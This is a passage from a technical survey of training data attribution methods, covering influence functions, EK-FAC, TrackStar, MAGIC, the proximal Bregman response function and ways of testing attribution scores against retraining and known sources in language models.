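In a test on a small model trained on Wikipedia text, one training step on the method's top ten examples changed the probability of the query's text by 78 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a word search and 9 per cent for a version of TrackStar. The test somewhat favours the method, because both count changes in either direction. Berdoz and colleagues tried the method only on GPT-2-type models.

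### Current software

Three open-source libraries cover most of these methods: Kronfluence, dattri and Bergson, the newest, from the research group EleutherAI. The paper *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares the three by finding the largest model each could handle on one machine with eight A100 graphics cards.

| | Bergson | Kronfluence | dattri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, gradient similarity | 72 billion | 32 billion | 1.5 billion |
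| Largest model, EK-FAC | 14 billion | 14 billion | 0.77 billion |
| Stores gradients on disk | Yes | No | Partly |
| TrackStar | Yes | No | No |
| DataInf and LoGra | No | No | Yes |

These figures come from Bergson's own developers. They suggest using dattri to compare many methods on a small model, and Bergson or Kronfluence to run EK-FAC on a larger one. LoRIF and Influcoder have their own code.

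Bergson can either store compressed gradients for later queries or score the training data as it reads it. Scoring during reading needs no compression and almost no storage, but the user has to choose the queries in advance. According to Quirke and colleagues, Bergson and Kronfluence skip the experts in recent versions of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The scores would therefore leave out a large part of the network.

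Quirke and colleagues also measured accuracy on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Both scores are lower than in the tests by Li and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch, but EK-FAC scored higher than TrackStar there too. A method that follows the whole training run did far better than either.

### Choosing a method

The number of queries usually determines which method to use. A developer explaining one strange output doesn't need a store that takes days to build, but an auditor with thousands of outputs can't wait for a new pass over the data for each one. The sizes below are guides based on the tests above, most of which ran on a single machine.

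| Model size | Query examples | Available storage | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand parameters | Any number | Under 1 GB | Exact Hessian | Impossible for large models |
| Up to 14 billion | One or a few | A few times the model's size | EK-FAC on texts chosen by a word search | Misses texts that use different words |
| Up to 14 billion | Up to a few hundred, known in advance | A few times the model's size | EK-FAC, with one pass for all queries | New queries need another pass |
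| Up to 7 billion | Thousands, over time | 1–2 TB for 2 million examples | LoGra, or TrackStar for facts | Less accurate than EK-FAC |
| 7–70 billion | Thousands, over time | 0.1–1.5 TB for 2–4 million examples | LoRIF | Tested at this size only on fine-tuning data |
| Up to 72 billion | A few, known in advance | Almost none | Gradient similarity, scored on the fly | Poor at predicting the results of retraining |
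| Up to 4 billion | Many, on similar texts | About 1 GB per million examples | Influcoder | Unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text |

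## What influence scores measure when the assumptions fail

EK-FAC, LoGra and similar methods approximate the influence formula, but large neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind it. Their loss has many minima and is flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers often stop training before it converges. The software still returns a score for every training example, so users need to know what those scores estimate.

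Flat and downward-curving directions distort the scores most visibly. The formula divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature, so a curvature of 0.0001 magnifies the gradient 10,000 times, and a negative curvature reverses its sign. Damping adds a constant to each curvature, and too little can make the distortion worse. For example, damping of 0.01 changes a curvature of −0.02 to −0.01, which doubles that direction's contribution and leaves its sign wrong. The damping has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature, unless the software uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature.

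### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether Koh and Liang's good result for a small network extends to other networks. They began with networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on the Iris data (four measurements of each of 150 flowers). The rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

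They then tested larger networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The table shows rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. Each correlation comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the largest scores.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
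| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Accuracy generally fell with size, but it also depended on the data and the test image. Weight decay did not always help. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, VGG13 reached 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was itself a poor standard for judging influence scores there. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph.

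*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests, so part of their trend may have been noise. But Epifano and colleagues computed scores and retrained for the last layer only. With the earlier layers frozen, that layer's loss is convex, so depth should matter less than for a whole network.

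Epifano and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply as the number of network parameters grew, but they attribute the drop to the way accuracy was tested. When they deleted an MNIST image and continued training, the test loss fluctuated instead of settling, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They also show two cases with a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimates match the real effects except in scale, while in the other they differ substantially. They conclude that such tests do not prove the scores wrong, though by the same argument the tests can't prove them right.

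### Five differences between a score and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain much of this disagreement. They begin with retraining from scratch without one example, then change the procedure in five steps until it gives the influence estimate:

1. Start retraining from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap.
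2. Penalize movement away from the trained parameters. This adds the proximity gap.
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimize. This adds the non-convergence gap.
4. Replace the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. This adds the linearization error.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately. This adds the solver error.

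The warm-start gap arises because retraining from different starting points can produce different models when the loss has several minima. Suppose a model scores applicants by adding *a* points for a steady job and *b* points for owning a home. Its training data contain one applicant with both and one with only a job, and each should score 2. The only perfect fit is *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. If the second applicant is deleted, any values of *a* and *b* that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Retraining from the old values leaves them unchanged, so someone with only a job still scores 2. Gradient descent from zero instead reaches *a* = *b* = 1, and the same person scores 1. The influence score for the deleted applicant is zero, which is correct for retraining from the old values but not for retraining from zero.

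The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the diagonal of the Hessian has the same effect as adding a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from the trained parameters. In a direction with curvature *h*, damping keeps a share *h*/(*h* + λ) of the undamped effect. At λ = 0.001, that share is 99.9 per cent for a curvature of 1, half for a curvature of 0.001, and 1 per cent for a curvature of 0.00001. The choice of λ therefore affects how far the model can move in each direction, so influence scores computed with different values of λ measure different quantities.

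The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early. For the line fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), the loss has its minimum at θ = 1.643. Suppose training stopped at 1.2. Deleting (1, 1) and continuing to the new minimum raises θ by 0.492, but continuing with all three points would have raised it by 0.443. Nine tenths of the change therefore comes from the extra training rather than the deletion.

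### The proximal Bregman response function

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) remains after the first three steps. It describes how removing an example changes the trained model when the model is kept close to its current weights and outputs.

For each training example, let *y* be the network's new output, *y*ₛ its current output, and ℓ the loss as a function of the output. The Bregman divergence is

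D(*y*, *y*ₛ) = ℓ(*y*) − ℓ(*y*ₛ) − ∇ℓ(*y*ₛ)ᵀ(*y* − *y*ₛ)

This is the height of the loss above its tangent at the current output. If the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, D is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays the same. If θₛ are the current parameters, deleting example *z* gives the parameters that minimize

average of D over the training data + ½λ‖θ − θₛ‖² − (1/*n*) L(*z*, θ)

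The first term penalizes changes to the outputs on the training data, and the second penalizes changes to the weights. The third favors a higher loss on *z*, which cancels the effect that *z* had in training.

For squared error, D is half the squared difference between the new and current outputs, so using it amounts to replacing the training labels with the model's own predictions. In the example where training stopped at θ = 1.2, the three labels become 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6, which the current line fits perfectly. Without damping, subtracting the loss on (1, 1) raises θ by 0.015. The influence function estimates 0.014, and neither figure includes the effect of further training.

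The slope of D is zero at the current outputs, so the curvature of the first term is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix. An influence score with this matrix and damping is therefore the exact derivative of the PBRF, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasizes. The derivative is exact only for a tiny change in weight, so deleting a whole example still leaves a linearization error, as the 0.014 and 0.015 show.

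Bae and colleagues measured each gap by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. The units differ between models, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
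| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the difference comes from the first three gaps, which separate the PBRF from retraining. Only the last two are errors in estimating the PBRF. These errors were almost zero for the image networks but not for the transformer, which most resembles a modern language model.

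They also compared influence scores with the actual changes in test loss on MNIST. The table gives rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores tracked the PBRF much better than they tracked retraining from scratch. Each network had only 20 randomly chosen deletions, so chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.44 in either direction. Random examples also tend to have small effects, which makes this test harder than Koh and Liang's test on the most influential images. The table is good evidence that the scores follow the PBRF, but it can't show exactly how badly they predict retraining.

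In further tests on a multilayer perceptron, more weight decay reduced every gap, and a wider network had a smaller linearization error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Raising the damping term λ until the scores look stable may therefore improve the estimate of the PBRF but worsen the estimate of retraining.

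The PBRF has become a common way to interpret influence scores for neural networks. Grosse and colleagues adopted it for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a way to avoid the classical assumptions.

### Which questions the PBRF answers

The PBRF shows what would happen to a prediction if the current model fitted one record less closely and otherwise changed as little as possible. This helps to find the records that support an output, or to decide which ones to inspect first. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10 per cent of the MNIST training images and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20 per cent contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, whereas a random selection of the same size would contain about 20 per cent.

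A borrower may ask whether the lender would have refused her if a certain record had never existed, and a court may ask whether a copyrighted book made a model capable of some output. Both questions are about a model retrained from scratch without the disputed data. The PBRF keeps the model close to weights that the data helped to produce, so a small score doesn't show that the retrained model would behave the same way.

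A developer can partly check a score without computing the PBRF. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the current weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracted one result from the other. The subtraction removes most of the effect of longer training. On four data sets, the differences correlated with the influence scores at 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they retrained only without the example.

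### When each retraining gives a different model

Even retraining from scratch does not give a single value for a training example's influence if the result depends on the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Suppose a lender's network estimates an applicant's risk of default at about 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds. Deleting one old loan from the training data lowers the average estimate by 0.2 points. To measure this effect with a standard error of 0.1 points, the lender would need about 1,800 training runs with the loan and 1,800 without it.

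Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the retrained model as random. Their distributional attribution compares the whole range of predictions that training might produce with and without an example. They suggest three measures of the difference:

- Mean influence is the change in the average prediction.
- Variance influence is the change in how much predictions vary between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions, based on how far predictions would have to move to turn one into the other.

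These measures can disagree. Suppose every training run that includes a record gives a risk of 90 per cent, while half the runs without it give 80 per cent and half give 100. The record then has a mean influence of zero, but removing it makes the predicted risk depend more on the seed.

In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest mean influence changed the distribution of predictions less than removing the next point along. Removing that second point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. Some MNIST images also affected the variance far more than the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

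To avoid retraining for every deletion, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data with different seeds. They estimate how each model's parameters would have differed without the example, then compare predictions from the original and estimated parameters. In a test on data about concrete, the estimated predictions were closer to those of retrained models than the original predictions were.

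Distributional attribution explains the training procedure, so it suits a developer who plans to retrain and wants to know what to expect. But a rejected applicant usually wants an explanation of the particular model used to reject her.

### Groups of similar or dependent examples

Adding up the effects of deleting single points can understate the effect of deleting them as a group, even if every estimate is perfect, as with the duplicated point (3, 6). If a language model learned a fact from 50 documents, deleting any one of them may change nothing, while deleting all 50 could remove the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues list such missed group effects among the reasons researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target.

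Adding up the effects of individual records can also overstate their effect as a group. If a prediction depends on two records together, deleting either may lower its probability by 40 percentage points. The two effects add up to 80 points, but deleting both records lowers the probability by only 40.

The approximation also gets worse as a larger share of the data is removed. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew too. But groups can be easier to test than single examples, because their effects are more likely to stand out from the noise of retraining. Basu and colleagues recommend testing groups for this reason on data sets as large as ImageNet. If the question is about all of one borrower's loans or all copies of a text, it is better to define the group first and test its removal as a whole.

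### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach, unrolled differentiation, follows the training run instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum. It calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have altered each update and, through those updates, the final parameters.

For plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η, let *r* be the accumulated effect on the parameters of slightly reducing the weight of example *z*. It starts at zero, and each step updates it to

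new *r* = *r* − ηH*r* + η∇L(*z*)

The last term adds the example's direct effect on that step, and the middle term shows how the rest of the data counteract the effects of earlier steps. After the last step, *r*/*n* estimates the effect of deleting the example.

If the curvature *h* and the gradient *g* stay constant in some direction, *r* approaches *g*/*h*, which is the influence formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that influence functions are the limit of unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the loss isn't convex. This helps explain why influence scores can work for neural networks.

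A shorter run does not reach the limit in flat directions. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, *r* reaches nearly all of *g*/*h* for a curvature of 1, 63 per cent of it for a curvature of 0.01, and 1 per cent for a curvature of 0.0001. Damping of 0.01 gives similar shares of 99, 50 and 1 per cent. One can therefore read damping of about 1/(η × number of steps) as a rough allowance for the limited length of a training run.

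Unrolling every step of a long training run takes a lot of computation. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), divides the run into segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs checkpoints from during training, whereas an influence function needs only the final model, but it doesn't have to replay every step as full unrolling does.

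### MAGIC and the replayable run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative of the whole training run exactly. It also changes the target from how models would behave on average without some data to how this particular model would have turned out without it, if everything else about its training had stayed the same. The initial weights, the order of the data and all other sources of randomness are therefore fixed. No method can predict variation between seeds from the data, so fixing the seed removes an error that even the best method would otherwise have.

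The MAGIC paper tested its method by repeatedly removing a random 1 per cent of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC predicted the size of the changes as well as their order.

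These are by far the best results for neural networks described here, but random deletions rarely remove a whole group of similar examples. A random 1 per cent sample contains both copies of a duplicated record only about once in 10,000 draws. The correlations therefore don't show how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing every copy of a text.

MAGIC also has two demanding requirements. The developer must be able to replay the run exactly, which rules out a model whose data order or settings are lost. Training must be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth, though developers can often modify them. It's best to make those changes before training, because otherwise MAGIC explains a modified run rather than the one that produced the deployed model.

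The amount of computation MAGIC needs depends mainly on the number of queries. The method works backwards from one output and finds that output's sensitivity to every training example in a single pass through the training run. Each new query needs another pass, which takes at least about as much computation as the training itself. That may be acceptable for one disputed output from a fine-tuning run of a few hours, but not for thousands of outputs or for pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their experiments because neither scales well to many queries.

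The recursion for *r*, by contrast, runs forwards and gives the effect of one training example on every possible output, so it suits a user who already suspects a particular record.

### Errors that build up during training

Deng and colleagues examined where methods that follow the training run go wrong. As their standard for comparison, they left an example out of one update and kept the rest of the run unchanged. This is a smaller change than deleting the example, which a run of ten epochs would normally use ten times.

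Errors in influence scores can come from describing the training procedure wrongly, from approximating it, or from hardware effects such as rounding. The hardware errors were small. The largest error of the first kind came from assuming plain gradient descent when training used AdamW, which also averages past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. AdamW-influence was therefore developed to follow the real updates. The table shows rank correlations with the true effects.

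| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

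Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but it didn't always make the estimate useful. For a convolutional network at the highest learning rate, the correlation rose sixfold, but only from 0.015 to 0.090.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. A higher learning rate makes each step larger and the linear estimate worse, and the errors accumulate over later steps. AdamW-influence therefore ranked examples used near the end of training almost perfectly but was much less accurate for those used early. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates each example's error without retraining. In tests on MNIST, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so users could use them to identify which scores to distrust.

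For choosing training data during a run, they recommend matching the optimizer and scoring each candidate by its effect a limited number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead captures more of the effect but accumulates more error. On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. In all four settings, scores with a short or moderate horizon worked at least as well as scores from a complete run.

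The same findings favour short fine-tuning runs with a low learning rate when someone will need to explain a prediction. Developers who may later need to trace an output should save the optimizer's state and the order of the data along with the weights. Deng and colleagues tested nothing larger than Llama 3.2-1B, so the size of these errors in models with tens of billions of parameters is unknown.

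## Testing influence scores against retraining and known sources

A developer can check a ranked list of training examples by retraining the model on altered data, or by seeing whether examples already known to matter rank high. The same method can pass one check and fail the other, so a published result is of little use to readers unless they know which check was used.

### Leaving out one example

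The most direct test measures leave-one-out effects and compares them with the scores:

1. Choose training examples from the whole ranking, for instance 20 from the top, 20 from the bottom and 20 at random, so that the test can also reveal influential examples that the method missed.
2. Retrain the model without each one, keeping everything else the same.
3. Subtract the query's loss in the original model from its loss in each retrained model.
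4. Compare these differences with the scores. A rank correlation checks the order, and a plot shows whether the scores are also the right size.

For a logistic regression, this takes 60 retrainings and a single seed, because training always ends at the same minimum. For a neural network, the effect of one example is usually too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and *s* is the acceptable standard error, each version of the training data needs about 2σ²/*s*² runs. The earlier figure of 1,800 runs with an old loan and 1,800 without it assumed σ = 3 percentage points and *s* = 0.1. For a group of loans whose removal shifts the estimate by 4 points, a standard error of 1 point is enough, which takes 18 runs for each version.

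### Removing the top of the list

A common alternative to removing one example is to remove the *k* highest-ranked examples together, retrain, and measure how much less likely the output becomes, because the effect of removing a group is much easier to measure. Removing any *k* examples could have some effect, so the test also needs a model retrained without *k* random examples of similar length and word frequency. Another model, retrained without the *k* best matches from a keyword search, shows whether influence scores improve on a method that needs much less compute.

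The models in each comparison should start from the same initial weights and see the remaining data in the same order. The developer repeats the comparison with different initial weights each time. If the top examples matter no more than random ones, they have a 50 per cent chance of showing the larger effect in each repeat. The probability of this happening every time is 6 per cent for four repeats and 3 per cent (1/32) for five, so significance at the 5 per cent level requires at least five repeats. Each repeat needs three models: one trained on all the data, one without the top examples and one without the random examples. Five repeats therefore need 15 models for one query.

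This test shows whether the group matters, but not which of its members do.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which the earlier comparisons of approximations used, tests influence scores on *m* models retrained on random subsets of the training data, often halves. The predicted output for a subset S is the sum of the influence scores in it:

*g*(S) = Σ score(*z*), over all examples *z* in S

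If *y*(S) is the actual output of the model trained on S and there are no ties, the rank correlation between *g* and *y* is

LDS = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a subset's rank by *g* and its rank by *y*.

Suppose a tiny model has four training loans, whose scores for a predicted default are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.2 for D. There are six ways to choose half of them:

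| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Risk of default after retraining | Actual rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 3 | 4 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| B, D | 0.2 | 5 | 0.55 | 5 | 0 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 6 | 0.30 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The scores put A and B together at the top, but these two loans are nearly identical, so having both adds less than the sum of their scores.

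One set of retrained models can serve any number of queries. For a single query, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√(*m* − 1) for *m* models, which is 0.10 for the 100 models that Li and colleagues trained and 0.05 for the 400 that Quirke and colleagues used. If the random seed causes as much variation in the output as the choice of subset does, even perfect predictions would correlate at only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging four seeds per subset raises this limit to about 0.89 but requires four times as many models.

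Random halves of the training data, like the random deletions in the MAGIC tests, rarely leave out a whole group of sources. If ten documents state a fact, only about 1 in 1,000 random halves omits all ten.

### Finding known examples

A recovery test takes training examples with a known property, such as sentences that state a certain fact, and counts how many rank at the top by influence score. The usual measure is precision at 10, the share of the top ten examples that have the property.

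Testing scores against known sources takes far less computation than the other tests because it needs no retraining. But the model may have learned a fact from other sentences, in which case scores that correctly identify those sentences will fail the test. To guard against this, the developer can train a second model without the known sources and keep only the queries that this model gets wrong. That requires two models per property, and several seeds to make sure the difference between the models comes from the data.

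### Grammar in GPT-2-type models

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a recovery test with this safeguard. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, each time training one model on the full data and another on the data without the sentences carrying a particular property. For the four grammatical properties, the test set contained pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A pair counted only if the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model did not.

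They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which removes whatever the two have in common. For the largest model, these were the average shares of the top ten that carried the property:

| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
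| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four. Most of the sentences without the target property still had a partial cue, so the low figure for reflexives does not mean that the other sentences in the list were irrelevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it also links a boy to a masculine pronoun.

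BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight, found reflexives 100 per cent of the time. It matched the best influence method on word order and did worse on the other two properties. The test's design almost guaranteed the perfect score. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so after the subtraction BM25 gives higher scores to sentences that contain "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexives by their word forms, so every such sentence counted as correct.

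The subtraction also requires a wrong answer to compare with, which someone explaining a single output may not have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" and word order, but much worse results for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### Facts in the same models

The factual queries were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Here a training sentence counted as correct only if it named both. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences were correct for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of mixed text, and at most 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC.

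In K-FAC's results for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19 per cent named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to rescaling every gradient to a length of 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The sentences with one entity are harder to judge. A model can get a question right because the answer is a common word in its training data, and in that case sentences that only repeat the word did help to produce the output.

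BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, but this time the subtraction hurt its results. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so BM25 doesn't score sentences higher for also mentioning Paris. It improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that their models were small, all had the GPT-2 architecture, and used a single seed. The single seed matters most for the facts. Of 601 facts with enough support in the mixed text, the full model alone got 52 right, and the filtered model alone got 30 right. For Wikipedia, the numbers were 261 and 158. Filtering itself explains some of the facts that only the filtered model got right, because removing sentences about Warsaw also removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But the two models were also trained on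 their data in different orders, and one seed isn't enough to tell how many facts only one model would have gotten right without any filtering. If chance accounts for about 30 facts in each direction, more than half of the 52 queries were badly chosen, which partly explains the low recovery rate.

The labels are imperfect too. In a hand-checked sample, only 62 per cent of the sentences the filter marked as having question word order had it, and the filter missed 38 per cent of the sentences with that word order. The 50 per cent for K-FAC on this property is therefore only approximate.

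### Removing 60,000 sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran the removal test on 15 grammatical phenomena. They wanted to know which sentences help a model learn a construction without containing it, so they first set aside every sentence that matched hand-written rules for the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of a Wikipedia corpus, and retrained models with 67 million parameters from the same initial weights. They used EK-FAC to compute influence on an average over several hundred sentence pairs per phenomenon, and measured accuracy on other pairs.

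Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of initial weights. The extra loss averaged between 3 and 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices after each removal. It covers the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples to remove, and one kind of reflexive.

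| Phenomenon | Random sentences removed | BM25's choices removed | Direct examples removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative quantifiers ("more than 5 forks") | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Passive | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
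| Regular and irregular plurals | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 62.1 | 60.8 | – | 33.6 |

Removing influential sentences without the construction did more damage than removing sentences with it (direct examples). This is less surprising given that the direct examples were chosen at random and many others often remained. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, the 60,000 removed were only 13 per cent of all direct examples.

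Some accuracies fell far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy was 51 per cent after random removal and 6 per cent after removal of the influential sentences. Losing the rule would only reduce a model to guessing, so these models must have come to prefer the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for phenomena the models had not learned well, the removal may only have shifted their preferences for the test's artificial sentence patterns. That weakens the conclusion about grammar, but the results are still evidence that the scores find sentences with a real effect. The experiment tested whether the selected groups matter, but not whether the scores predict how much they matter.

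Retraining took far more computation than scoring. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models in about 5,700 hours on H100 graphics cards, while fitting the curvature and computing the scores took 190 hours on L40S cards.

Both grammar studies took their reflexive sentences from the same test suite. BM25 found reflexives every time in the recovery test, but removing the sentences it chose did hardly more harm than removing random ones. The two studies used BM25 differently, which may explain the contrast. Dai and colleagues searched for all the words in the test sentences, including names and nouns that have nothing to do with the rule. Removing the sentences found by searching for "themselves" alone might have done more harm.

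The results for existential "there" agree more closely. K-FAC's rate in the recovery test was 86 per cent. In the full ranking by Dai and colleagues, before they set aside the direct examples, 90 per cent of the top 100 sentences contained the construction, compared with 1.2 per cent of the corpus. The share fell to 15 per cent for the top 60,000, so a recovery rate depends on how many top-ranked sentences are counted.

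### Tracing facts to documents

Influence methods did worse in three earlier attempts, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, to find the documents behind a factual statement. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts that were new to it, and BM25 found the supporting examples better than TracIn, the gradient method that uses several checkpoints. Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, found that it did worse than BM25 at retrieving documents that state the fact. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents that support the fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

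A document that states a fact is easy to find by keyword because it usually contains the same names as the query. It may still have had little effect on the model, especially if many other documents repeat the fact. Dai and colleagues point out that defining relevance as stating a fact can give different results from defining it as changing the model's output. If influence scores do worse than BM25 at finding documents that state a fact, that is therefore only weak evidence about how well they find documents that changed the output. BM25 is still the better tool for someone who only wants documents that state the fact, and it needs no access to the model.

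DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, compares attribution methods on tasks such as fact tracing. Its fact-tracing data contain altered documents, which make the sources harder to identify. Such a benchmark shows which method performs best on a given task, but two methods with the same result may have found different documents.

### Whether the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) therefore compared the rankings themselves in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five data sets, producing 35 models. For each model, they scored 1,000 random documents with 12 methods. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

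Rank correlations between families of methods were low, and the correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern hardly changed with the model or the data set, so it probably comes from the methods themselves.

More surprisingly, agreement was also poor within the gradient family. Simple gradient similarity and a version corrected for curvature had a negligible average rank correlation. Yet Schoenegger and Roth found that scores from one method could predict quite well which of two documents the other would score higher. They conclude that methods can produce different overall rankings but still give the same result for which of two documents matters more.

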